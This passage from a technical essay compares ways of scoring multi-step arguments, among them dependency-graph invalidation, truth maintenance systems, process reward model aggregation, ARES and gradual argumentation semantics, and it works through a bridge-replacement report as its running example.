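Literal full invalidation rejects three steps that independent scoring passes: B, F and C. It rejects F and C only because the graph makes B look indispensable to F. Once the graph shows E as a separate reason for F, the two rules disagree only about B. That disagreement is reasonable because B is a good inference from a false premise.

Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, measured this effect on simulated research records in which some of the experiments supporting claims later failed. A method that flagged everything downstream of a failure wrongly flagged 30.3% of the claims that were still justified by another route. Their own method, which stores each set of evidence that is enough to support a claim, wrongly flagged none. The simulation was built around such sets, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program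 works. The 30.3% also depends on how many alternative routes the researchers put into the data.

AI judges tend to make the same mistake when they update a conclusion. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten language models on a simple selection task: choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the priority. When the same candidate also had the highest score, and the answer should therefore have stayed the same, the models were right only 46.7% of the time. When the answer should have changed, they were right 93.1% of the time. Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised the first figure to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding 8.6 points to a baseline of 54.9% in the five models that received the instruction.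 A judge with this habit would reject F on learning that the traffic count was wrong.

Models can also fail in the opposite direction. *NAQD-Env*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether AI agents withdraw the work that depends on something invalid while continuing with the rest. Across three models and three prompts, agents made at most 6% of the withdrawals they should have made. Both results are a good reason to ask the AI judge only for local judgments and have an ordinary program propagate them through the graph.

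The program still depends on getting the sets right, because once the rule recognises alternatives, a spurious link can also keep an unsound claim acceptable. If the extractor records A and D as independent reasons for B, then B remains acceptable when the traffic count fails, because the design table appears to support it alone. When Kumar and colleagues added spurious supporting links equal to 10% of the total, 23.4% of the statements that should have been blocked remained acceptable. At 30%, the figure was 61.2%.

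A real inspector might also have used the traffic count to calculate the girder's safety margin. E would then depend on A, and both reasons for F would fail if A did. An evaluator should therefore look for shared premises before treating two reasons as independent.

### Why the average is not a verdict on C

Suppose instead that the traffic count is right and the cost comparison G is wrong. Under full invalidation with alternatives, G and C fail and the other five steps pass. The score is 5 of 7, the same as when A failed, even though the report still supported replacing the bridge in that case and no longer does.

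| | A fails | G fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report still support C? | Yes | No |
| Full invalidation, with alternatives | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Independent scoring | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Partial credit, λ = 1 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Partial credit even ranks the two cases in the wrong order. G is only one arrow from the end, so its failure reduces the credit of only one step, the recommendation (C), which the average treats as one step among seven. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* objects to averaging in the training of process reward models for a similar reason: it gives every step equal credit regardless of which one was responsible for the result.

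For a verdict, the evaluator should read the value of C itself. Full invalidation with alternatives gives C a 1 when A fails and a 0 when G fails, which is what the highway authority needs to know. Independent scoring can't distinguish the two cases, because C's local judgment is a pass in both.

### Truth maintenance systems

Computer scientists met the same problem when they built programs that reason from assumptions they may later have to give up. Jon Doyle gave it the first full treatment in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). A truth maintenance system runs alongside a reasoning program and stores each inference as a justification, which lists the beliefs that support a conclusion. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that in Doyle's system every belief is either "in" or "out", and a belief is in if at least one of its justifications holds. Beliefs can't support each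 other in a circle.

A justification can also require that some other belief be out. In the bridge report, A might be in unless an official count contradicts it. When someone enters the official figure of 1,200, A goes out, and so does B, because its only justification needs A. F loses one justification but stays in through the other, and so does C. Doyle's system therefore gives the same 5 of 7 as full invalidation with alternatives. It also treats B correctly, because "out" means only that the system has no current grounds for a belief, not that the belief is false.

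Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, and de Kleer found this too restrictive. One of de Kleer's programs looked for faults in electronic circuits, a task that involves comparing incompatible guesses about which component has failed. In de Kleer's system, each conclusion instead carries a label listing the minimal sets of assumptions that support it. The system builds the labels from the premises up:

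- B needs both of its premises, so its label is {A, D}.
- F can come from B or from E, so its label is {A, D} and {E}.
- C needs F and G, so the system adds G to each of F's sets. The label is {A, D, G} and {E, G}.

De Kleer requires four things of a label. Every set in it must be free of contradictions and enough to derive the claim. No set may contain another, so listing {E, G} rules out {A, E, G}. The label must also be complete, meaning that any consistent set of assumptions that supports the claim contains one of the listed sets.

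C survives a failure if at least one of its sets is still complete. After A fails, D, E and G remain, so {E, G} is complete and C stands. If the authority began to doubt the inspection as well, neither set would be complete and C would fall. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of methods for revising beliefs, lists such what-if questions among the advantages of de Kleer's approach.

G is in both sets in C's label, so C loses all support if G fails. If G holds, C loses all support only if E fails along with A or D. The authority should therefore check the cost comparison next, even though the known error concerns traffic.

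These labels contain only premises, so they don't cover errors in inference, such as an engineer misreading the design table. An evaluator can account for such an error by treating "the inference to B is good" as another assumption. C's first set would then contain this assumption along with A, D and G, and its second set would not change.

Labels can become very large. Provan (1988) showed that the work of finding all the minimal sets grows exponentially with the number of assumptions in almost all cases. For example, a claim with twenty linked premises, each resting on either of two independent reasons, has 2²⁰ minimal sets, or about a million. An evaluator with one list of local judgments needs only a single pass through the graph. Labels are worth computing only when the evaluator expects to ask about many different failures.

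More recent systems use the same ideas to keep track of what AI models have established. In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each remark in a conversation into an update, and a conventional program applies the update to a dependency map. The program finds what a withdrawn premise affects by following the arrows forward from it, in time proportional to the size of the map. This takes less than a microsecond in a conversation of 2,000 turns. But the program flags every record with a path from the withdrawn premise, so it would flag F and C along with B unless the two arguments for F are separate records.

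### Repairing a failed step

Full invalidation changes V(s), the final value of a step, but it needn't change L(s), the local judgment. If the evaluator stores both, it can easily reverse the invalidation. Suppose a second survey shows that the bridge does carry 12,000 vehicles a day. The evaluator changes the local judgment on A to a pass and recalculates. This restores B, and the score becomes 7 of 7. Nobody has to recheck the inferences to B, F or C, because those judgments never depended on whether A was true.

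The repair takes more work if A's content changes. The engineer replaces 12,000 with 1,200, and A is now true. The old local judgment on B was that 2029 follows from the design table and a count of 12,000, so someone has to check the table again with the new count. Suppose it gives 2065. B then becomes "the fatigue life ends in 2065", which is a sound claim but gives no reason to think the bridge unsafe by 2030. The inference from B to F now fails, and F rests on the inspection alone. F's wording hasn't changed, so the rechecking stops there. The evaluator has redone two judgments, one on B and one on the inference from B to F, and has left D, E, G and C alone.

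A step that contains its own error still fails after its premise is corrected. If the engineer had also misread the table, B would stay failed after the correction to A. Chen, Zhang and colleagues build this into their reward, so repairing a prerequisite restores full credit only to later work whose own evidence still holds. They also separate removing an error from establishing something in its place, and this part of their scheme is too generous for arguments. If the engineer deleted the false count without replacing it, A would still get no credit, but the formula would return B to full credit because nothing upstream would count as broken. B would then have full credit with no traffic figure to support it. An evaluator should treat B as unsupported until the report contains a new count.

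It can be hard to tell whether a change upstream matters, so Wang and colleagues designed their system, Tether, to be cautious. When a newer version of a component appears, Tether marks earlier passes that depend on the component as "unsettled" rather than failed, even if the old version is still fine. The agent then has to verify the software again before publishing it. In simulated histories that stated the dependencies along with the verdicts, agents using Tether published 0.3% of the items that had a failure upstream, compared with 62% for agents whose memory stored separate facts. Discarding every stored pass after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks.

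None of this works if the evaluator stopped judging at the first error. De Kleer describes a similar problem, in which a program finds a contradiction, abandons a line of reasoning halfway through, and later returns to it. The program can reinstate the conclusions it had already drawn, but it is missing the ones it had not yet reached. An evaluator that stopped at A would skip six checks, then have to make all six once somebody corrected the count. Chen, Liu and colleagues avoid such gaps in computer-checked proofs by putting a placeholder where a step fails and checking the rest as if that step had been proved. A mathematician can then confirm the missing facts. In one example, confirming a single intermediate result was enough to settle the later steps that relied on it.

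## Combining step judgments that may be wrong

The scores for the bridge report were based on a judge who gets every step right. Real judges sometimes fail a good step (a false alarm) or miss an error. Any rule that combines their judgments also combines their mistakes, and those mistakes affect the result much more under some rules than others.

### False alarms in a long argument

Suppose an argument has 50 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and the judge fails 2% of good steps. Under full invalidation, one failed step is enough to reject the argument. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a sound argument is accepted with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose one step contains a fatal error, and the judge detects such errors 80% of the time. This argument is accepted only if the judge misses the error and passes the other 49 steps, which happens with probability 0.2 ×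 0.98⁴⁹, or about 7%.

Averaging the step judgments has the opposite problem. Even with a perfect judge, 49 of the flawed argument's 50 steps pass, so it scores 0.98. With the fallible judge, a sound argument also scores 0.98 on average, and the flawed one scores 0.964. Chance moves a single score by about 0.02, which is more than the 0.016 gap between those averages.

A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would accept 95% of sound arguments under the strict rule. It would also accept 19% of flawed ones, up from 7% with the first judge. The first judge accepts fewer because, even when it misses the fatal error, it has a 63% chance of rejecting the argument over a false alarm on another step. If half of all arguments are sound, 83% of the accepted ones are sound with either judge, but the second judge's rejections are more reliable. Of the arguments it rejects, 94% are flawed, compared with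 59% for the first judge.

The table adds two other ways to deal with false alarms. The judge detects 80% of fatal errors throughout, and the second reader has the same error rates as the first.

| False-alarm rate and rule | Accepts a sound argument | Accepts the flawed argument |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, reject on any alarm | 36% | 7% |
| 2%, reject on two or more alarms | 74% | 45% |
| 2%, reject if an independent second reading confirms an alarm | 98% | 35% |
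| 0.1%, reject on any alarm | 95% | 19% |

Letting an argument pass with one flagged step is a poor rule, because the flag is often correct. Adding a second reader removes nearly all the false alarms, but the two readers together confirm only 64% of fatal errors.

Full invalidation counts only the alarms on steps that the conclusion depends on, so its result also varies with the argument's structure. If the conclusion needs 20 of the 50 steps, a sound argument passes 67% of the time at the 2% false-alarm rate. The first-error cut-off counts alarms on all 50 steps, so the same argument still passes 36% of the time.

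A 2% false-alarm rate per step is realistic for the judges of early 2025. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested judges on ProcessBench in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. On the benchmark's hardest problems, OpenAI's o1-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 74.8% of the flawed ones. The best model the researchers trained scored 78.8% and 64.8%. If those solutions had ten steps each, the false-alarm rates would be about 0.9% and 2.4% per step.

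### Mistakes that come together

All of these figures assume that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. That is doubtful for an AI judge, because the same biases can affect every step. Suppose one argument in ten uses an unusual notation, and a judge wrongly flags 20% of the steps in those arguments and none in the others. Its overall false-alarm rate is still 2%, but it now accepts 90% of sound arguments instead of 36%. It rejects almost every sound argument that uses the unusual notation.

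A developer can check for this by counting the alarms on a set of arguments known to be sound. If mistakes were independent and occurred at the 2% rate, 36% of 50-step arguments would have no alarms. A much higher share would mean that the alarms cluster.

Correlated misses are more dangerous. If an argument contains three fatal errors and the judge's misses are independent, the judge misses all three only 0.8% of the time. If the errors come from one misconception that the judge shares, the judge misses all three 20% of the time. Extra readers don't help if they share the misconception too. Correlation also matters for false alarms. If a second reader always agreed with the first, the third row of the table would be the same as the first.

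One source of correlation between errors is the argument itself. According to *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, an AI judge that reads a whole chain may accept a late step because the judge relies on an earlier, invalid one. Both mistakes then push the verdict toward accepting the argument.

### Process reward models

To build a process reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. The developer then trains it on solutions with labelled steps. The finished model reads a solution once and gives a score, typically between 0 and 1, at the end of each step.

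The score's meaning depends on how the steps were labelled. If people or an AI judge labelled them, the score estimates the probability that a step is correct. Monte Carlo estimation, a cheaper method, needs only the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and they labelled the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer. This measures whether the solution can still reach the right answer, which is possible even after a mistake. In the bridge report, a completion that began with the false traffic count could still recommend replacement because of the inspection, so the method might well label A correct.

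Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying such scores makes no sense, because they all estimate the same final result. If a three-step solution has a 50% chance of success after each step, the product is 12.5%, but the chance of success is still 50%. They also found that these labels teach a model less about where errors are. On ProcessBench, a model trained on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. (The score, called F1, is high only if the model does well on both correct and flawed solutions.)

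### Turning step scores into one score

The four common ways to combine a solution's step scores are to take their product, their minimum, their average, or the last step's score alone. The product is the first-error cut-off formula with probabilities in place of ones and zeros. Some researchers also use the geometric mean, which corrects the product for length by taking its nth root, where n is the number of steps.

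| Solution | Product | Minimum | Average | Geometric mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, all at 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50 steps, one at 0.05 and the rest at 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 steps, one at 0.70 and the rest at 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The product ranks the short solution with a doubtful step above the long one with no visible fault. The average and the geometric mean both rank the solution with an almost certain error above the short one. The minimum gives the most sensible order here, but it can't distinguish one doubtful step from five. The last step's score is useful only if the model lowers it for earlier errors, which it didn't do in this example.

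### Choosing among candidate solutions

Researchers usually compare these methods by best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, a process reward model scores them, and the researchers check whether the top-scoring solution has the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that the product of the step scores worked slightly better than the minimum. They called the difference minor and noted that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions.

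Later studies disagree about the best method:

- *SPARE* (2025) found that the last step did best, while the minimum and the product sometimes did worse than a model that scores only the whole solution.
- In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the average was slightly ahead. The researchers still adopted the minimum, because one error invalidates a proof.
- *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five methods on problems with images and found the geometric mean best or nearly best.
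- In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last step and the product were never more than about one point apart on average.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to where the training labels came from. They recommend using the last step's score for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum of the step scores for models trained on labels from people or AI judges. This fits what the scores mean. In their tests, the last step's score did significantly better than the other two methods for several models trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the trend was the opposite for models trained on labels from people or AI judges. But for three publicly released models trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score never had the best average, and the methods were less than two points apart.

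Adding up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer may help more than changing the formula for combining step scores. *SCAN* (2025) scored each solution by its lowest step score, then gave each candidate answer the sum of the scores of the solutions that reached it. The answer with the highest total was right more often than the answer from the single highest-scoring solution. This works for problems with short answers, where many solutions can agree, but a highway authority usually has only one report to assess.

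The methods score so similarly partly because best-of-N accuracy depends only on the answer. It doesn't measure how good the chosen arguments are. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product and the geometric mean using one of Qwen's process reward models, with 32 candidate solutions per problem. On 500 grade-school problems, the two methods chose different solutions 121 times, yet each got 447 answers right. On 500 harder problems, they chose different solutions 216 times and got 372 and 369 right.

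A right answer is also weak evidence of good reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven process reward models on 259 solutions to olympiad-level problems. Each solution had the right answer but contained an error. Their two models located the error in 56% and 65% of the solutions, and the other nine located it in fewer than 30%. Best-of-N accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a formula if the evaluator cares about the argument.

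Zheng also tested whether a solution could score higher by leaving out a step. If a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.45. Deleting the third step raises it to 0.65, even if the argument needed that step. The product rises whenever the deleted step scored below 1, as long as the other scores stay the same. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below it, and the minimum rises only if the deleted step scored lower than every other step.

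In practice the model scores the shortened solution again and may notice the gap. Zheng therefore put the rescored versions into the candidate pools and counted how often the selection changed. It changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all seven models on both problem sets, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen model the difference was only one or two points, which could be chance. An arguer who knew the evaluator multiplied step scores would still have a reason to skip steps, at least with the weaker models.

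When the purpose is grading, averaging step scores makes bad reasoning look better than it is. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) ranked language models by the average score of their steps, and the lowest-ranked model scored about 77% as high as the top model. Under a stricter score that penalized the first error, the gap between top and bottom was about 52%. Adding penalties for format and for the first error to the step scores also brought them closer to human judgments.

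*PRISM* (2026) keeps the average but uses it only to rank solutions that have the same verdict, which seems a good use for it. A checker gives each solution a verdict and calculates its share of correct steps, with neutral steps counting half. A solution judged wrong can't rank above one judged correct, however high its share.

### Learning how errors carry forward

A developer can also build the combining rule into the training of the process reward model. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does this with solutions marked right or wrong only at the end. For each point in a solution, the model estimates the probability that an error has occurred by then. A formula combines these estimates into one probability for the whole solution, which is compared with the mark during training.

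The strict weakest-link formula uses the highest estimate. When the researchers tried it, the model learned to give meaningful estimates only at the end of a solution, because the last estimate was enough to predict the mark. They replaced it with a weighted average that weights each estimate p in proportion to e^(p/α). For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37, and the weighted average is 0.52 at α = 1 and 0.87 at α = 0.2. A smaller α makes the rule stricter by bringing the average closer to the maximum, but every step still influences the training.

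With the larger of two base models, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 38.1 for the best of the other methods that used no human step labels. It also had the highest average in best-of-N selection, 55.2% against 54.2%, although the researchers multiplied the step scores in that test. Its ProcessBench score is still far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got with human labels.

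A weakest-link rule can't represent a solution that recovers from an error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore estimate two probabilities for each step. The break probability b is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid until then. The repair probability r is the chance that it fixes or replaces reasoning that was invalid. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

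v × (1 − b) + (1 − v) × r

If b is 2% and r is zero, the probability of validity after 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, as before. If r is 10% at every step, the probability settles at about 83%. In the bridge report, F could count as a repair because the inspection replaces the failed argument from traffic. The method can therefore allow for some independent reasons without a dependency graph, although it doesn't record which reason repaired the argument.

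Gan and colleagues' method averaged 74.4% best-of-N accuracy on six sets of solutions from different language models, barely above the 74.1% of Qwen's model, which was trained on much more step-level data. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered this average by 0.8 points. It lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in a search where the scores decided which unfinished solutions to continue, probably because a search that doesn't allow for repair abandons solutions that could still recover.

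### ARES

Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability, or ARES, is the method that *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* introduces for judging a claim when its premises are themselves uncertain. It starts with a probability for each unsupported premise and a judge that estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly a set of claims supports another claim. In the experiments, a language model chose one of seven labels from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the researchers converted the label to a number. One run of ARES works like this:

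1. Put each unsupported premise into a set, or leave it out, at random according to its probability.
2. Ask the judge how strongly the claims now in the set support the next claim, and record the number.
3. Add that claim to the set with a probability equal to the number. Then return to step 2 for the claim after it.

ARES repeats the run many times with fresh random draws. A claim's final score is the average of its recorded numbers.

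In the bridge report, the claims to score this way are B, F and C. Suppose the highway authority gives the traffic count A a 50% chance of being right and the inspection E an 80% chance, and is certain of D and G. The judge scores B at 0.9 if A and D are in the set, and at 0 if A is missing. It scores F at 1 if the set contains B or E, and at 0 otherwise. It scores C at 0.9 if F and G are in the set, and at 0 if F is missing.

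In one run, A might stay out while E goes in. B then gets 0 and stays out, F gets 1 because of the inspection and goes in, and C gets 0.9. Over many runs, the averages approach these values:

- **B:** 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- **F:** B and E are both missing in 0.55 × 0.2 = 11% of runs, so F scores 0.89.
- **C:** 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.80.

Multiplying the probabilities of the two uncertain premises and the three inferences would give C only 0.32, because the product treats the traffic count and the inspection as if C needed both. ARES also handles shared premises correctly if the judge does. If the inspection relied on the traffic count, F would lose both reasons in the same runs.

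The number of runs needed for a given accuracy comes from a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the scores of all m claims are within ε of their exact values, the evaluator needs

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. With δ and ε both at 0.1, that is 205 runs for the three claims in the bridge report, 265 for ten claims and 346 for fifty. Length adds little, but halving ε quadruples the number. ARES doesn't have to question the judge again about a set of claims it has already seen, so in the experiments it used only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples.

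The bound covers only the error from random sampling. If the judge consistently overrates an inference, more runs make the score more precise but don't correct it. Small doubts also add up. In a chain of 50 claims where each depends on the one before, a judge that gives every sound inference 0.98 leaves the last claim with a score of 0.36. The researchers chose the pass mark from labelled examples, which helps, but a single pass mark for the whole chain will still be harder for late claims to reach than for early ones.

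ARES did best on long artificial chains. Each chain applied made-up rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG", and the researchers removed one rule so that every claim from that point on was unsound. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, ARES scored 90.3% (the average of its F1 scores for sound and unsound claims), 27.6 points above the next best method. On chains of 50 steps, ARES scored about 89%, while GPT-4o mini scored 38.5% when it judged the whole chain at once.

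Much of that gap arises because the test, like the one by Mukherjee and colleagues, counts inherited errors, which a judge doesn't catch by correctly assessing each step on its own. When the researchers inserted errors that no later claim relied on, the plain judge scored between 97% and 100%, about the same as ARES. ARES's advantage comes from carrying errors forward, which an ordinary program can also do if it has a good dependency graph.

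ARES's advantage disappeared on more natural mathematics. On PRMBench, a set of worked solutions with errors added by its creators, the plain judge scored 64.3% with GPT-4o mini and 67.5% with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while ARES scored 64.0% and 63.6%. A process reward model from Qwen scored 74.9% on its own and 73.6% as the judge inside ARES. The researchers attribute the lost advantage to errors spreading less in natural solutions and to annotators not always labeling the steps they spread to. On DeltaBench, a set of long AI-written solutions, ARES led with GPT-4o mini, but only by about a point over checking each claim against everything before it, and it fell behind simpler methods with Qwen3-4B.

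The researchers also used ARES to choose between an original PRMBench solution and its altered version. When they compared only the scores of the final steps, ARES picked the original 66% of the time and the plain judge 25%. Random choice would score 50%, so the plain judge probably gave both final steps the same score in many pairs, with ties counting against it, as one would expect if the last step looks fine in both versions. When they compared average scores, ARES picked the original 73% of the time, but checking each claim against all the preceding ones raised that to 79%. ARES may be worth the extra calls to the judge when evaluating the conclusion of a long argument, where the final score has to reflect every earlier step, but a simpler check is probably enough for ranking short solutions.

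## Weighing a claim that has several reasons

When the traffic count fails, full invalidation with alternatives keeps the score of F (the claim that the bridge will be unsafe by 2030) at 1, because the inspection still supports it. But the highway authority had two reasons to believe F and now has one, which ought to lower the score somewhat. In mathematics, losing one of two proofs wouldn't matter, since one correct proof is enough. Claims about bridges, policies and people usually rest on several reasons of differing strength, and there may be reasons against them too.

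### Argument maps

An argument map is a dependency graph that includes objections as well as support. Kialo, an online debating platform, has thousands of them. Each debate starts from a central claim, and users attach "pro" and "con" claims to it or to each other. For *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024) collected 2,959 public debates with 377,182 claims. At least half of those claims have nothing attached to them.

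An argument map shows which reasons support or attack a claim, but not how strong the claim is given those reasons. Gradual semantics are formulas that calculate this strength. Each claim starts with a base score between 0 and 1 for how plausible it is on its own. The formula then raises the claim's score for supporting reasons and lowers it for attacking ones, depending on how strong each reason is.

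Thieyre and colleagues took the base scores from Kialo's users, who can rate a claim from 0 to 4. In a debate about eating meat, 185 people rated the claim that its taste brings a pleasure vegetarian food can't fully match. Their average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42. But 66 people gave the lowest rating and 45 the highest, so most held views far from the base score.

### DF-QuAD

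Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, proposed the method known as DF-QuAD, which is among the most widely used. It has three steps:

1. Combine the strengths of the supporters: S = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …
2. Combine the strengths of the attackers in the same way to get T.
3. If S is larger than T, move the base score b towards 1, to b + (1 − b) × (S − T). Otherwise move it towards 0, to b − b × (T − S).

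Suppose F has a base score of 0.5, B has a strength of 0.7 and E has a strength of 0.6. The two reasons combine to 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88, and F gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94. If the false traffic count reduces B to 0, only E supports F, and F falls to 0.80. An objection with a strength of 0.5 would then lower F to 0.55.

If the inspection fails as well and there is no objection, F returns to its base score of 0.5, not to 0. The base score works like another independent reason, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 is also 0.94. A base score of 0.5 makes sense if the authority has other grounds for worry, such as the bridge's age. But an evaluator who enters 0.5 only for lack of information gives half credit to an unsupported claim. With a base score of 0, F would get 0.88 with both reasons, 0.60 with the inspection alone and 0 with neither. This is a graded form of full invalidation with alternatives,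 and it is safer when the arguer must prove the claim.

The numbers also depend on the formula. The quadratic energy model (QEM), another popular method, adds the strengths of the supporters, subtracts those of the attackers, and converts the result e into e²/(1 + e²) when it is positive. With the same inputs, F gets 0.81 with both reasons and 0.63 with the inspection alone. None of these scores is the probability that the bridge is unsafe.

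*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that QEM satisfies a condition called strict monotonicity and DF-QuAD doesn't. The difference shows up when a reason has a strength of exactly 1. In DF-QuAD, if B and an objection both have a strength of 1, they cancel out and F stays at 0.5 however good the inspection is. A judge who often assigns a strength of 1 will therefore lose information.

### Linked premises

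DF-QuAD treats every supporter as an independent reason, which is wrong for linked premises such as A and D. If both start with a strength of 0.9 and the evaluator enters them as two supporters of B, B still gets 0.95 after A fails.

*A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the strengths of linked premises. B then gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if neither premise has failed, and 0 if either has. Linked premises can also count against a claim. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which bad weather and absent friends are together a reason not to have a picnic, so the objection should weaken if either is unlikely.

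Rago and colleagues compare two ways to treat a premise that has no evidence behind it. Their example is the argument that humans cause climate change because carbon dioxide emissions and temperatures are both rising. The argument has a weight of 0.8, the evidence for its premises has strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, and the emissions data faces an unsupported objection.

- An older method multiplies the weights of the argument and its evidence, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.43. An argument with an unsupported premise gets 0, so the objection has no effect.
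- Their own method gives each premise a starting value, which here is the square root of 0.8, or 0.89. It adjusts each value for the evidence on both sides and multiplies the results, which gives 0.88. A premise without evidence keeps its starting value.

The older method is close to full invalidation and suits an argument that is supposed to be complete. The newer one is fairer to ordinary debates, where people leave obvious things unsaid, but it is easier to manipulate. Rago and colleagues show that adding a step can change the newer method's result. They add the claim that rising emissions lead to more extreme weather, treat that inference as certain, and argue from extreme weather rather than directly from emissions. The conclusion's score rises from 0.88 to 0.96 under the newer method but stays at 0.43 under the older one.

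### How far a failure reaches

In DF-QuAD, a claim's effect on another claim shrinks with the distance between them. Thieyre and colleagues built chains in which each claim attacks the next and every base score is 0.5. Adding an attacker directly to the final claim changed that claim's strength by 0.25. Each extra link between the new attacker and the final claim halved the change, which fell to 0.016 at a distance of five links. The effect also halves with each extra link in a chain of supporters.

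The distance formula for partial credit has the opposite effect. It left B with 0.37 and C, which is further from the false traffic count, with 0.05. In DF-QuAD, a failure affects distant claims less because each claim in between has some plausibility of its own. That is reasonable for a public debate, where people have other grounds for most of what they say, but wrong for a calculation, where a mistake in the first line can ruin the last one. An evaluator can prevent this weakening by giving a base score of 0 to every claim that the arguer derives from others. A failure then passes through a single chain of supporters at full strength.

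### Counting one source twice

Suppose the authority receives a consultant's memo, a councillor's letter and a newspaper article, all saying that corrosion has made the bridge unsafe. If all three rely on the same inspection, the authority has only one reason, but DF-QuAD and QEM both count three. The table shows the strength of F, which has a base score of 0.5, when an evaluator enters the same reason, with a strength of 0.6, several times.

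| Times entered | DF-QuAD | QEM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Evaluators can make this mistake honestly, but a dishonest arguer can also cause it by restating one reason in different words. Under DF-QuAD, ten versions of a reason with a strength of only 0.2 raise F to 0.95, slightly higher than B and E raise it together. Restating also protects the arguer when the reason is false. If the evaluator spots the error in only one of three versions, the other two keep F at 0.92. Full invalidation with alternatives has the same weakness, because it keeps the claim if even one version survives.

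Adding the inspection to the map as a shared source solves only part of the problem. If the inspection fails, all three documents now fail with it. Unless it fails, each document gets a strength of 0.6 from it, and the formula still combines the three as if they were independent.

Kialo forbids duplicate claims and lets moderators merge them, which works as long as a moderator notices them. In *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, Amgoud and David build the correction into the formula by reducing the strengths of similar attackers before combining them. In *Evaluation of Analogical Arguments by Choquet Integral*, Amgoud argues that supporters need the same treatment, and that a method should also allow for reasons that are worth more together than apart.

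Asking whether a single discovery could refute both reasons is a better test of their independence than comparing their wording. Two inspectors who examined the girder separately may write almost the same sentence, and both should count. The memo and the newspaper article may have hardly a word in common even though they are not independent.

### Bayesian argument mapping

Probability theory can handle shared sources without a special correction. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each claim has a probability for every combination of the things it directly depends on. The laws of probability then determine how new evidence about one claim should change belief in the others. In a project called BARD, Korb and colleagues built software for groups to reason this way.

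Suppose one contractor did both the traffic survey and the inspection, and is 75% likely to be competent. If the contractor is competent, each of the two reasons for F has an 80% chance of being good, independently of the other. If not, neither reason is good. Overall, each reason has a 60% chance of being good, and DF-QuAD would combine them to 0.84. The true chance that at least one is good is 0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72. The second reason therefore adds 0.12, half of the 0.24 it adds under DF-QuAD.

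If the traffic survey turns out to be bad, the authority should also trust the inspection less, because the failure is evidence that the contractor is incompetent. In the network, the chance that the inspection is good falls from 60% to 30%. Under full invalidation, independent scoring and partial credit, however, E keeps its full score because no arrow connects it to A. If the survey figure was wrong only because a clerk at the authority added the extra zero when copying it, the mistake is not evidence about the contractor, and E should stay at 60%.

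The network's drawback is that it needs many probabilities. For a claim with five direct reasons, each either good or bad, someone has to supply 32 of them unless the evaluator makes simplifying assumptions, whereas DF-QuAD needs only one base score per claim. People are also likely to disagree about a number like the contractor's 75%, though they at least have to state it to use the network.

### Whether people follow these principles

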